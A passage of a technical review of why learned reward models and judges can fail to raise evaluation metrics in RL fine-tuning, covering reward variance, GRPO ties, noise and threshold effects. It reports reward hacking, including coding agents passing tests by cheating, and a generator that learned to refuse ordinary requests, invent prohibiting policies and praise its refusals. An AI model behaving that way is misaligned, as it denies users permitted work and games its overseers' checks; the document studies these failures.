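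The correlation of 0.98 follows partly from the covariance formula in the first section, which implies that a scorer with more widely spread scores will show a larger rise in its own mean. The correlation of 0.83 is more informative, but it comes from only six scorers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.98. The paper's rank correlations fit only one ordering of the six by ground-truth gain after the first epoch: 50%, 75%, 100%, 25%, compressed, 0%. So the scorer with the highest variance came third. The compressed scorer beat the 0% model, which had nearly three times its variance but ranked only 58.7% of the generator's pairs correctly. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the ground-truth gain better than either did alone, with a correlation of 0.94. This fits the covariance formula, which includes both the spread of the rewards and their correlation with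 the metric.

For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model could raise the ground-truth reward faster than training on the ground truth. This advantage disappeared in longer runs, where the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. All five learned models had more variance than ArmoRM but ranked only 59% to 66% of the generator's pairs correctly, so much of their variance was probably error.

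### The best scorer depends on the generator

Reward variance depends on both the scorer and the generator. Suppose two outputs to a prompt are equally good, and each of two scorers gives a high score to a different one of them and the same low score to everything else. A generator that sometimes writes the first output but almost never the second can learn from the first scorer but not from the second, which gives all its likely outputs the same score. The reverse is true for a generator that sometimes writes the second output but almost never the first. Razin and colleagues use this construction to prove that no single scorer is best for training every generator.

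They also trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 generators against four public reward models, whose scores on the RewardBench benchmark ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the largest ground-truth gain differed between generators and was not always the most accurate. High variance did not guarantee the largest gain either. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest benchmark score, had the highest variance for every generator and produced the largest rise in training reward, but because it was inaccurate, it did not produce the largest ground-truth gain.

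Low variance in a reward model's scores for the generator's outputs may help explain the *RewardBench 2* result in the previous section, where reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to help a generator built on a different base model. A developer can check for low variance before training by scoring a few outputs for each of a few hundred training prompts.

### When every output in a group ties

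In GRPO, if all outputs in a group get the same score, each score equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. Implementations add a small constant ε to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero, so the run continues normally, but that prompt contributes no reward signal to the step.

Ties are common when the reward is pass or fail. If each output passes independently with probability q, all G outputs in a group tie with probability q^G + (1 − q)^G. The table below includes the near and far cases from the first section, with a pass-or-fail reward instead of the logit.

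| Pass probability | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 (near case) | 14% | 1.4% | 0.02% | below 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.00003 (far case) | 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.95% | 99.8% |

In the far case, even *DeepSeekMath*'s groups of 64 would almost always tie, whereas the logit would still rank all 64 explanations. Groups also tie when every explanation passes, so a pass probability of 0.95 gives the same tie rates as 0.05. Ties among passing explanations are less worrying because the generator has little left to learn on those prompts.

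The average pass rate over a training set is a weak predictor of how many groups will tie. If half the prompts always pass and half always fail, the average is 50% and every group ties.

Ties can also become more frequent during training. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, trained a model to operate phone apps with rule-based rewards. The share of advantages within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% at the start to 48% later, which they attribute to the generator repeating the same action more consistently. They also point out that with a KL penalty, a tied group still affects the generator, because the penalty is then the only part of the objective with a gradient and it pulls the generator back toward its starting point. This pull is zero at the first step, so a run in which every group ties from the outset leaves the generator unchanged.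 If ties become common later, the pull can undo earlier progress.

### Measuring how often groups tie

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, propose tracking the Advantage Collapse Rate, the share of groups in a batch whose rewards have a standard deviation below a threshold, typically 0.000001. GRPO already computes these standard deviations, so measuring the rate adds almost no computation.

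Six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, were trained on 500 mathematics problems using groups of eight answers. Each run took 500 steps over the 500 problems, so a batch was in effect one group. Between 28% and 45% of training batches collapsed. For the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, about 25% of groups had only wrong answers and 15% had only right ones.

These rates are surprisingly high. He and colleagues chose problems that the same 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved 30% to 50% of the time. At those rates, only 1% to 6% of groups of eight should tie, but 40% did. During training, the model's pass rates on individual problems must therefore have been much closer to 0% or 100% than those earlier estimates. Counting ties during the run is more reliable than predicting them from an earlier estimate of difficulty.

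To find out whether early ties predict the outcome, He and colleagues compared 245 configurations: five model sizes, seven difficulty levels and seven group sizes. The average collapse rate over the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy on MATH-500 (R² = 0.617). The fitted line was

final accuracy = 51.4 − 29.6 × collapse rate,

so a collapse rate of 0.4 instead of 0.2 went with an accuracy about 6 points lower.

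This result supports using the tie rate as a warning sign, but it is weaker evidence that ties caused the low accuracy. Small models start out less accurate and tie more often on hard problems, so some correlation would appear even if ties did no harm. The regression also predicts final accuracy rather than the gain from training, even though the models started at very different levels. Before training, the smallest solved 6.8% of MATH-500 and the largest solved 68.4%.

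Neither study used a learned scorer. The rewards in the study by He and colleagues came from a program that compares the final answer with a key, and those in the study by Hu and colleagues came from rules. The mechanism also applies to learned scorers because the advantage formula uses only the reward values, but the frequency of ties may differ. A classifier whose pass or fail verdict is the reward ties exactly as often as a program with the same pass rates, and a judge with a coarse scale also ties often, as the next section describes. A reward model that returns many decimal places almost never ties exactly, so its collapse rate would be near zero even if its scores were 0.7001, 0.7002, 0.7003 and 0.7004.

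### What dividing by the standard deviation does

GRPO converts those four scores into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, as long as ε is much smaller than their standard deviation of 0.0001. Scores 1,000 times as far apart would give the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation makes small but real differences large enough to train on, so a compressed but accurate scorer like the one in the Pythia experiment should do better under GRPO than it did under RLOO.

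The rescue ends where ε takes over. He and colleagues show that the squared advantages in a group add up to

G · sd(r)² / (sd(r) + ε)².

If ε is 0.0001, a group with a standard deviation of 0.01 keeps 99% of the full advantage size. A group with a standard deviation of 0.0001 keeps half, and one with a standard deviation of 0.000001 keeps only 1%.

Above that range, the sum is close to G for every group, whether its outputs differ greatly in quality or not at all. This is a problem when the scores contain noise. Suppose each score is the output's real quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, as might happen with a judge that scores the same text slightly differently each time.

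| Spread in real quality | Share of advantage variance due to quality | Share due to noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 99% |

The division gives both groups equal weight. Without it, the group in the last row would produce advantages about a tenth the size of those in the first row, so its noise would have little influence. When a scorer can't separate a generator's outputs, RLOO therefore tends to change the generator little, while GRPO may change it in random directions. The mean score can stay flat in both runs, even though the GRPO generator has moved away from its starting point. This follows from the formula, but measuring the size of the effect would require an experiment that varied only the noise.

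### Getting the scores to differ

The most direct way to fix a learned scorer is to train it on the generator's own outputs. In the Pythia experiment, training only on on-policy pairs, rather than on none, doubled the reward variance and improved accuracy on the generator's outputs. A mixture produced the largest early gain in ground-truth reward, so replacing all the older data may be unnecessary. Razin and colleagues also suggest that combining several reward models lowers the risk of a flat objective, since one may separate outputs that another does not.

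When a pass-or-fail reward gives several outputs the same score, a graded score can separate them. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions from records of past conversations. Only an exact match with the reference answer earned the task reward, and their single graphics card limited them to groups of four. The task reward stayed at zero for several hundred steps. A bonus for correct formatting could still raise the total reward to 0.2, so a plot of total reward might have looked like progress. After they switched the task reward to an F1 score for word overlap with the reference answer, it had a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.03 by the fifth step.

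Restoring the spread removed one obstacle to learning, but the evaluation results still barely changed in short training runs. Training on the best of three datasets raised F1 on the LongMemEval benchmark from 0.141 to 0.155, while the average grade from a language-model judge went from 3.39 to 3.36 on a 5-point scale. The runs lasted around 100 steps or fewer and updated only a small set of added parameters.

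Larger groups reduce ties but require more outputs per prompt. In one of He, Sun and colleagues' comparisons, going from two to eight outputs per group lowered the collapse rate from 0.52 to 0.20, with little benefit beyond six. But if the total number of outputs is fixed, larger groups don't produce more passes on average, and their lower tie rate overstates their benefit. For example, with a pass probability of 0.05, 16 outputs contain 0.8 passes on average, whether they answer one prompt or four. One group of 16 has a 56% chance of containing both a pass and a failure, while four groups of four yield 0.74 such groups on average.

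Another approach is to filter out prompts whose groups tie, meaning that every output in the group gets the same score. In He, Sun and colleagues' comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, dropping tied groups raised MATH-500 accuracy from 65.0% to 67.1%, a gain of about two standard errors with three seeds. Since tied groups contribute no gradient in this set-up, dropping them mainly increases the weight of the other groups in the batch average, and the gain may come from the resulting larger steps. Sampling extra prompts to replace the tied ones reached 68.3% but took 1.8 times as much generation. Filtering also leaves the hardest prompts untrained, so a metric that depends on them will not change.

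Changing the generator's starting behaviour addresses prompts on which every output fails. In the GRUE tasks, the outputs tied because the models often did not attempt the task. A prompt template that states the task and the expected format may fix this with little effort. For example, He, Sun and colleagues' program gives credit only for an answer inside a specified box, so a model that never writes the box would fail every time, even with correct reasoning. Their template explicitly asks for the box. How much a template helps depends on whether the model can already do the task when told to.

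If the scorer cannot tell the generator's own outputs apart, the generator may need a little supervised fine-tuning first. On NarrativeQA, Razin and colleagues obtained a training reward of 0.10 from reinforcement learning alone and 0.54 when supervised fine-tuning came first. Supervised fine-tuning on 1% of the labelled examples for 40% of the usual steps was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after full supervised fine-tuning.

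Generic adjustments to the optimiser did much worse. Higher learning rates gave training rewards of 0.05 or less, and neither a higher sampling temperature nor a bonus for varied outputs improved on 0.10. A higher learning rate enlarges the whole batch's update, so prompts with little spread still contribute almost nothing relative to the others. More random sampling produces different outputs, but most of them have new flaws. Similarly, He, Sun and colleagues found in mathematics that raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the collapse rate from 0.46 to 0.08, but accuracy peaked at temperatures between 0.3 and 0.5.

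### Virtual reward samples

He, Sun and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization (AVSPO), adds invented rewards to a tied group. These rewards don't belong to any output and only change the group's mean and standard deviation. If all eight outputs fail, the algorithm adds small positive rewards, which raise the mean above the real outputs' rewards. If all eight pass, it adds lower rewards, which bring the mean below the real ones. With eight invented rewards, every real output gets an advantage of −0.81 in the first case and +0.81 in the second.

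Because every real output in the group gets the same advantage, virtual samples don't rank the outputs. They push the probabilities of all eight down or all eight up. He, Sun and colleagues prove that, on average, this shifts probability from failing outputs to passing ones. But for a prompt that the generator almost never passes, the useful part of the update is roughly proportional to the pass probability, while the random part does not shrink as that probability falls. In the far case, with a pass probability of 0.00003, the update would be nearly all noise.

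The reported gains are nevertheless substantial. For the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, accuracy on MATH-500 over five seeds was 58.6% with GRPO and 67.2% with AVSPO. The GSM8K results are harder to interpret because AVSPO's advantage there is partly a smaller drop in accuracy from the untrained model. The same model scored 80.2% before training, 49.8% after GRPO and 59.3% after AVSPO, and five of the six models remained below their untrained accuracy even with AVSPO. Some of the gap may arise because the untrained models were scored with the better of two prompts.

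AVSPO's rule would also have to change for use with a learned scorer, because it treats any tied group with a reward above zero as a success. If a judge with a scale from 1 to 5 gave all eight outputs a 1, the lowest grade, AVSPO would make all of them more likely. He, Sun and colleagues tested it only with pass-or-fail rewards from programs and leave graded and noisy rewards to future work. Hu and colleagues' version adds fixed rewards of 0 and 1 to the group, so outputs tied at 0.2 get a negative advantage and outputs tied at 0.8 get a positive one. This handles graded scores more sensibly, but tied outputs still get identical advantages, and the method depends on 0.5 being a reasonable dividing line between good and bad.

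## Do the score differences track what the evaluator measures?

Even when a scorer gives the generator's outputs clearly different scores, the differences can reflect the wrong quality or chance. Whether this can keep a metric flat depends on where the metric comes from.

As the first section showed, a scorer's mistakes about quality cannot keep its own mean score from changing, at least if the scorer always gives the same text the same score. Suppose the explanation classifier adds 1 to the logit of any explanation containing the word "because", and 40% of the generator's explanations contain it. Training makes the word more common, which can raise the mean logit by up to 0.6 without making any explanation sounder.

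A poor training signal therefore explains a flat metric in only two situations. Either the scores have so much noise or so many ties that they give the generator little guidance on how to improve, or the metric comes from labels or a separate evaluator, which may not favor the same outputs as the scorer.

### Noise slows the climb

The previous section showed that a judge's random errors can make up much of GRPO's advantages. These errors do not favour any particular output, so they slow the climb without changing its average direction. If r is the judge's average score for an output and e is the random error, the useful part of each advantage shrinks by roughly the factor

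sd(r) / √(sd(r)² + sd(e)²).

If the judge's average scores differ by 0.01 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.03, the factor is 0.32. The average step towards higher-scoring outputs is then about a third of its normal size, and the rest of the update is random movement. Averaging nine grades per output cuts the error's standard deviation to 0.01 and raises the factor to 0.71. This noise can keep the mean score flat in a short run, but the score should still rise in a longer one.

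### Agreement across prompts and within a prompt

When the metric comes from labels or a separate evaluator, the scorer has to agree with it on how outputs for the same prompt compare. Developers usually check the correlation between scores and labels over a whole dataset instead.

That overall correlation has two parts. Split every score into the average for its prompt and the output's deviation from that average, and do the same with the labels. Let b be the share of variance that lies between prompts and w = 1 − b the share within them, with subscript S for the scorer and M for the labels. If every prompt has the same number of outputs, then

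overall r = r(between) · √(b_S · b_M) + r(within) · √(w_S · w_M).

The first term is large when the scorer's scores and the labels are both low for every response to a hard prompt. Training cannot use this agreement because subtracting the group's mean removes it. The second term contains r(within), the correlation in the covariance formula.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compares GPT-5's grades, from 0 to 100, with stored quality scores used as labels. The data cover 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses: two from one Llama model, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. The correlation between grades and labels was 0.47 across all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt.

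Between-prompt differences made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The formula gives a within-prompt term of 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.06, so the remaining 0.41 of the 0.47 overall correlation came from prompt averages. With the same variance shares, the overall correlation would still be 0.41 if the judge could not rank responses to the same prompt at all, and at most 0.63 if it ranked them perfectly. An overall correlation of 0.47 is therefore weak evidence of whether a scorer can guide training.

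### How much of the possible gain a scorer captures

Landesberg's main measure is the recovery rate, the share of the possible best-of-n gain that the judge captures:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best responses − quality of random picks).

If random picks average 0.60 and the best responses average 0.80, a judge whose picks average 0.70 has a recovery rate of 50%. GPT-5's recovery rate was 21%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 23%. It picked the best of the four responses for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

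A low recovery rate is expected when r(within), the correlation between score and quality within a prompt, is low. Suppose scores and quality have a joint normal distribution within each prompt, with the same spread for every prompt. Then a response's expected quality rises linearly with its score, with a slope proportional to r(within), and the recovery rate equals r(within). Landesberg's results for five other judges, on about 500 prompts, are close to this prediction.

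| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Landesberg also tried calibration, which adjusts the judge's scores to match the labels more closely. Calibration that kept the scores in the same order raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery practically unchanged, as expected, because recovery depends only on which response ranks first. A developer who calibrates a scorer before training may therefore see a better validation figure without improving the guidance the scorer gives the generator.

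The choice of test outputs can be just as misleading. Adding a deliberately bad response to each prompt raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, although its ability to separate the four ordinary responses did not change. A generator's outputs for the same prompt tend to be similar, so the test without the bad response is usually the relevant one.

Landesberg tested selection, not training. Selection requires the scorer to be right on each prompt separately, while training accumulates small updates over thousands of prompts, so a weak but consistent signal can still move the metric. Suppose that for every prompt, 42% of explanations are sound by human labels, logits have a standard deviation of 1, and β is 5. A within-prompt correlation of 0.27 then predicts a gain of 2.7 percentage points in the share of sound explanations. An evaluation with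 500 outputs per model would fail to detect that gain more than five times in six.

The main benchmark also mixed responses from different generators and instructions. A pilot that sampled all four responses from one generator found an overall correlation of 0.70 but a recovery rate of 2.2%. The pilot had only 24 prompts and could easily have missed a substantial recovery rate, so it is weak evidence that a scorer can agree well overall without ranking responses usefully.

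### Ties from coarse scales

Part of GPT-5's weakness came from how coarsely it graded. It used only about 20 of the 101 possible grades, so 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt were tied. When the two grades differed, the better response got the higher one 68% of the time. Counting ties as coin flips lowers that figure to 55%.

How often outputs tie depends on the gap between usable grades relative to the real differences between outputs. Suppose the quality of the outputs to a prompt has a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and the judge's only error is rounding. If the quality scores fall at random positions relative to the rounding boundaries, the tie rates are as follows.

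| Gap between grades | Pairs that tie | Groups of eight that tie completely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 18% | below 0.01% |
| 5 points | 66% | 19% |
| 20 points | 92% | 79% |

The middle row resembles Landesberg's judge, and the last row corresponds to a judge with five grades. In best-of-n, a tie for first place forces a random choice. Partial ties do less harm in GRPO, because two tied outputs still get a useful advantage if the rest of their group scored differently. A prompt drops out of the update only when all the outputs in its group tie, so the second column overstates the damage to training.

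Asking for finer grades may not help, because GPT-5 already had a 100-point scale. Landesberg instead showed the same judge two responses together and asked which was better. On 7,000 matched pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and recovery in choosing the better of two rose from 21% to 61%. When the judge had previously tied two responses with different labels, it now chose one 98% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy. Much of the information needed to tell the responses apart was therefore available to the judge but lost when it graded them separately. The 7,000 pairs include 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad response, which raise both recovery figures, but Landesberg tested both methods on the same pairs.

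The improvement did not hold reliably with four responses. In an incomplete test, adding up the available pairwise preferences gave a recovery rate of 51%, compared with 21% for separate grades. But in stricter tests that compared all pairs and accounted for the tokens used, pairwise judging did worse than separate grades, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5. Pairwise judging also requires more judgments in training, since a group of eight outputs has 28 pairs.

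### Accuracy on the generator's own outputs

Scorers usually learn from outputs that other models or people wrote, and their validation data often comes from the same source. A scorer can then be much less accurate on the generator's own outputs than on its validation data, as in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

The drop can remove nearly all of the signal. A small student project trained a reward model on pairs of scored entries to Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. The model ranked 62.8% of held-out Kaggle pairs correctly, but only 52.1% of pairs of programs written by the generator. With 512 pairs, 52.1% is within one standard error of guessing, and the rank correlation between the model's scores and the programs' true results was −0.06. Brief further training on 512 pairs of the generator's own programs raised accuracy on other such pairs to 69.3% and the rank correlation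 to 0.56. The project had not yet shown that the refreshed model trained a better generator.

A pair accuracy of 52% also gives the generator little signal. The scorer pushes it in the right direction on 52% of pairs and in the wrong direction on 48%, a net agreement of 4%. At 69.3% accuracy, the net agreement is 39%.

Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, connect a scorer's early quality with the result of training. SanSi is a model that reads a question with several possible answers and returns a probability for each answer. It runs its layers in a loop, and its accuracy improves over the first few loops. Stopping it after one, two, four or eight loops therefore gives four scorers with the same parameters but different quality.

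The generator was SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model, and its task was to answer questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. At each of 400 GRPO steps, it wrote eight answers to each of eight questions. SanSi received the distinct answers as options, and the probability it assigned to each answer became that answer's reward. Training did not use the correct answers.

Gan and colleagues measured reward quality over the first 20 steps as an AUROC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher reward than an incorrect one (0.5 is random and 1 is perfect). After training, they used a language model to compare the generator's answers to 3,000 test questions with the reference answers. The table gives averages over three runs for each scorer.

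| Scorer | Early AUROC | Answers graded correct | Exact matches with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained generator) | – | 37.0% | 32.5% |
| SanSi, 1 loop | 0.779 | 37.5% | 9.6% |
| SanSi, 2 loops | 0.857 | 46.0% | 19.6% |
| SanSi, 4 loops | 0.914 | 51.1% | 29.4% |
| SanSi, 8 loops | 0.905 | 52.1% | 32.2% |

Training against the one-loop scorer did not measurably change the share of correct answers (+0.4 points, with an interval from −1.2 to +2.2), although results with the other scorers show that this test could detect a gain. The generator did change. Its answers became twice as long, and it improved by 11.6 points on one type of question but got worse on the other three, by 6.8 points on one of them. These gains and losses cancelled out in the total.

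The scorer's AUROC of 0.78 is well above chance, but training against it produced no gain. One possible reason is that the AUROC could be lower among answers to the same question. The metric's description suggests that it pools answers to different questions. If so, some of the 0.78 reflects easy questions, on which most answers are correct and get high probabilities. The scorer may also have become less accurate as the generator's answers changed. Gan and colleagues call reward quality only "a likely cause", and this caution seems right because the evidence covers four scorers, one generator and one dataset.

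The last row shows a different kind of flat metric. With the eight-loop scorer, the share of correct answers rose by 15 points while exact matches stayed at about 32%. The generator had learned to add harmless details, such as the year of a film after its title, so a developer who tracked only exact matches would have thought the run had failed. SanSi's reward often could not discourage these additions because the training program treated an answer and a slightly longer version of it as the same option.

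On-policy accuracy can also go out of date as training changes the outputs. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that no fixed reward stays effective as the generator improves, so developers have to keep updating the scorer. In experiments with coding agents, which earn rewards by passing software tests, the team added a judge of task quality and a monitor for cheating. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks that agents passed by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share they solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. These results are good evidence that repairing a reward can help, but weaker evidence about how quickly a learned scorer goes out of date, because most of the reward came from tests.

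### Gains under a separate evaluator

Even an accurate scorer has preferences that a second evaluator does not share. Write the training score as r = q + u and the second evaluator's score as m = q + v, where q is what the two have in common and u and v are particular to each. If q, u and v are uncorrelated for outputs to the same prompt, the covariance formula gives

change in r ≈ (var(q) + var(u)) / β,
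change in m ≈ var(q) / β.

The second evaluator's score rises by only var(q) / (var(q) + var(u)) of the training score's gain. If the outputs differ mostly in u, the training score rises and the second score stays nearly flat. The second score falls only if the training scorer's particular preferences conflict with what the second evaluator rewards, either from the start or after the generator has changed. The shared component q can differ from true quality because it also includes any mistakes that the two evaluators share, such as common biases of language-model judges.

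*Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise, a flat result and a small fall in a single application. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model at LinkedIn to turn a member's profile into a short job-search query. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge supplied the rewards, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge with stricter criteria graded queries for 1,000 profiles. Both judges score from −1 to 1.

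| Training method | Change under the training judge | Change under the independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a rule against copying | +0.266 | +0.111 |
| REINFORCE++ | +0.242 | +0.107 |
| RLOO | +0.243 | +0.093 |
| PPO | +0.107 | +0.017 |
| GRPO without the rule | +0.092 | −0.036 |

The best run's score rose 2.4 times as much under the training judge as under the independent judge. If the two scales are comparable, about 42% of the variance that training exploited was common to both judges. The independent judge used an additional criterion, so part of the gap reflects a different definition of a good query, not a mistake by the training judge.

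The PPO result counts as flat because the paper treats differences within 0.03 as ties, but it needs no special explanation. If 42% of PPO's training gain had carried over, the independent judge's score would have risen by 0.045, and an evaluation of this size cannot clearly distinguish that from the observed 0.017. PPO's training score may have risen less than the other methods' scores did.

Without the rule against copying, GRPO's evaluation score fell by slightly more than 0.03, although the training judge's score rose. Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest that the training judge sometimes gave high scores to text copied from the profile, and that GRPO's normalisation amplified these errors. Their rule gives the lowest reward to any query that repeats six consecutive words or tokens from the profile, or a date range. With the rule, GRPO had the largest gain in the table. But queries averaged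 17 characters both with and without it, so copied passages of that length must have been rare by the end of training, and it is unclear why the rule made such a large difference. The table also has only one result per method, so some of the difference could come from the random seed.

A larger experiment separates the scorer's accuracy on a fixed dataset from what happens when a generator is trained against it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen judges on its grades from 0 to 9, then trained three generators against these smaller judges. Some of the Qwen judges gave a grade immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

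The training score approached the maximum of 9 under both kinds of judge. The judges sampled their text at random, but any noise this added was too small to prevent the climb. When the training judges graded immediately, the reference judge's score rose and then fell, and larger training judges only delayed the fall. A developer who compared the untrained generator with a checkpoint from the decline could have found no difference.

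With judges that wrote out their reasoning, the reference score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Agreement with the reference judge on a fixed dataset had not predicted this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, these results stand out:

| Fine-tuned judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate grade | 87.8 | Fell |
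| 14B, immediate grade with a checklist | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | Rose |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Fell |

The dataset contained outputs from other models, so none of the agreement figures measured how well a judge would grade the texts that the generators eventually wrote.

The rise in score was not an improvement either. Liu, Yu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs from the Llama generator trained with the 4B reasoning judge. In every one, the generator refused an ordinary request, invented a policy that prohibited it, and added a note praising its own refusal. The reference judge gave these outputs high scores, and changing its instructions did not prevent this. The same generator won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, judged by GPT-4.1. In the notation above,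 q was large but consisted mainly of a weakness that several judges shared. A second language-model judge can therefore confirm a gain that a human reader would immediately reject.

An older example comes from image generation. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator learns to make images that a second network, trained alongside it, cannot distinguish from real ones. In *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, Pathak and Dufour (2023) also rewarded the generator for fooling a fixed classifier that had already been trained to detect generated images. They then tested the images on held-out classifiers trained to detect images from other generators.

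A small generator of handwritten digits learned to produce images that the training classifier labeled as real, but its pass rate on the held-out classifiers, the share of its images that they labeled as real, stayed low. Giving the training classifier more weight only ruined the images.

The method worked better on StyleGAN2, a larger generator of human faces. Training it against one ResNet-50 classifier raised its pass rate under other ResNet-50 classifiers from about 1% to 95%. Under classifiers with different architectures, pass rates were lower and varied much more, averaging 49% for Inception-v3 and 69% for MobileNetV2. FID, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, stayed near 37.

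Even classifiers with the same architecture gave different results. One generator trained against a MobileNetV2 classifier passed another such classifier 98% of the time and six others at most 2% of the time. These classifiers seem to have learned different subsets of the flaws in generated images. Training against several of them at once made the generator much better at passing classifiers it had not been trained against. In GAN training, unlike reinforcement learning, the generator receives gradients directly through the classifier, which makes it easier to find weaknesses that random sampling might miss.

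## Can scores rise while the metric stays the same?

A pass rate measures how many outputs score above a threshold, so training can raise every score without changing the pass rate if no output crosses the threshold. Accuracy can also stay flat if the scorer's ratings of right and wrong cases rise together.

### Counting threshold crossings

In the first section's example, the classifier's logits have a standard deviation of 1, and an explanation passes if its logit is above 0. The mean logit is −0.2 in the near case and −4 in the far case. Suppose training raises every logit by the same amount.

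| Rise in every logit | Pass rate, near case | Pass rate, far case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 0.003% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 79% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 96% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 16% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 50% |

A rise of 1 in the mean logit adds 37 percentage points to the pass rate in the near case and 0.13 in the far case. With 500 explanations from the improved far generator, a developer would expect 0.7 passes and have an even chance of seeing none. The mean logit of the same explanations would clearly show the improvement, because a rise of 1 is about 16 standard errors.

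If every logit rises by a small amount δ, only explanations that scored between −δ and 0 cross the threshold from fail to pass. The pass rate therefore rises by about δ · f(0), where f(0) is the density of logits at the threshold. This density is 0.39 in the near case and 0.00013 in the far case, so the same small improvement raises the pass rate about 2,900 times as much in the near case as in the far case. The covariance formula gives the same answer, since for these logits the covariance between passing and the logit is exactly f(0).

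The approximation fails for large shifts in the far case because the density at the threshold grows as the outputs approach it. For a rise of 1, it predicts a gain of 0.013 points, a tenth of the true gain. The growing density also means that the pass rate rises slowly at first and then sharply. If the mean logit climbs steadily from −4 to 0, the pass rate stays below 1% for the first 42% of the run.

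The mean logit can rise without raising the pass rate. Suppose 10% of a generator's explanations are garbled and have a logit of −8, and training turns them into ordinary failures with a logit of −1. The mean logit rises by 0.7, but no explanation has crossed the threshold, and the best failing explanations are no closer to it.

### When nearly every output already passes

The same arithmetic applies above the threshold. At a mean logit of 4, the pass rate is 99.997%, and no realistic evaluation could detect an increase. Gains are also hard to detect at somewhat lower pass rates. If 95% of outputs pass, eliminating 40% of the failures raises the pass rate to 97%, but an evaluation with 500 unpaired outputs per model would detect that gain only about 37% of the time.

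A maximum score can also mean that the generator has stopped doing the task. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator to write claims that a source document contradicts or does not support, and a detector to catch them. The detector reads each claim ten times. The generator's reward is the share of readings in which the detector misses the error, but it is zero if the detector misses it all ten times.

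The full method also checks whether a claim is unsupported. Without those checks, the average reward on 500 held-out examples was 1.0, the maximum. (The published formula allows at most 0.9 with ten readings, so this experiment probably used a slightly different version.) The researchers read ten of the claims and found no hallucinations. Ten is a small sample, but if half of the claims had been hallucinations, a sample of ten would contain none only about once in 1,000 times. Because every reward was at the maximum, further training had no score differences to learn from.

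### Sigmoid saturation

So far we have assumed that training raises the logits equally well wherever they start. That depends on which number serves as the reward. Many classifiers report a probability instead of a logit, using the sigmoid function

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid's slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the threshold (a logit of 0) but only 0.018 at a logit of −4. Two explanations whose logits differ by 0.1 therefore differ in probability by about 0.025 near the threshold and by 0.0018 near −4. The scorer still ranks them correctly near −4, but this flattening, called saturation, makes their rewards almost the same.

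A lemma in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) bounds the compression. If all logits lie between −R and R, a difference in probability is at most 1/4 of the difference in logits and at least 1/(3 + e^R) of it. The lower bound is 1/58 for R = 4 and about 1/22,000 for R = 10.

The covariance formula gives the increase in the mean logit at the optimum. With β = 1, the increase is 1 in both of our cases if the reward is the logit, but about 0.21 in the near case and 0.026 in the far case if the reward is the probability. Lowering β to an eighth would bring the far case up to about 0.21, but a training run that contains both kinds of prompt normally uses the same β for all of them.

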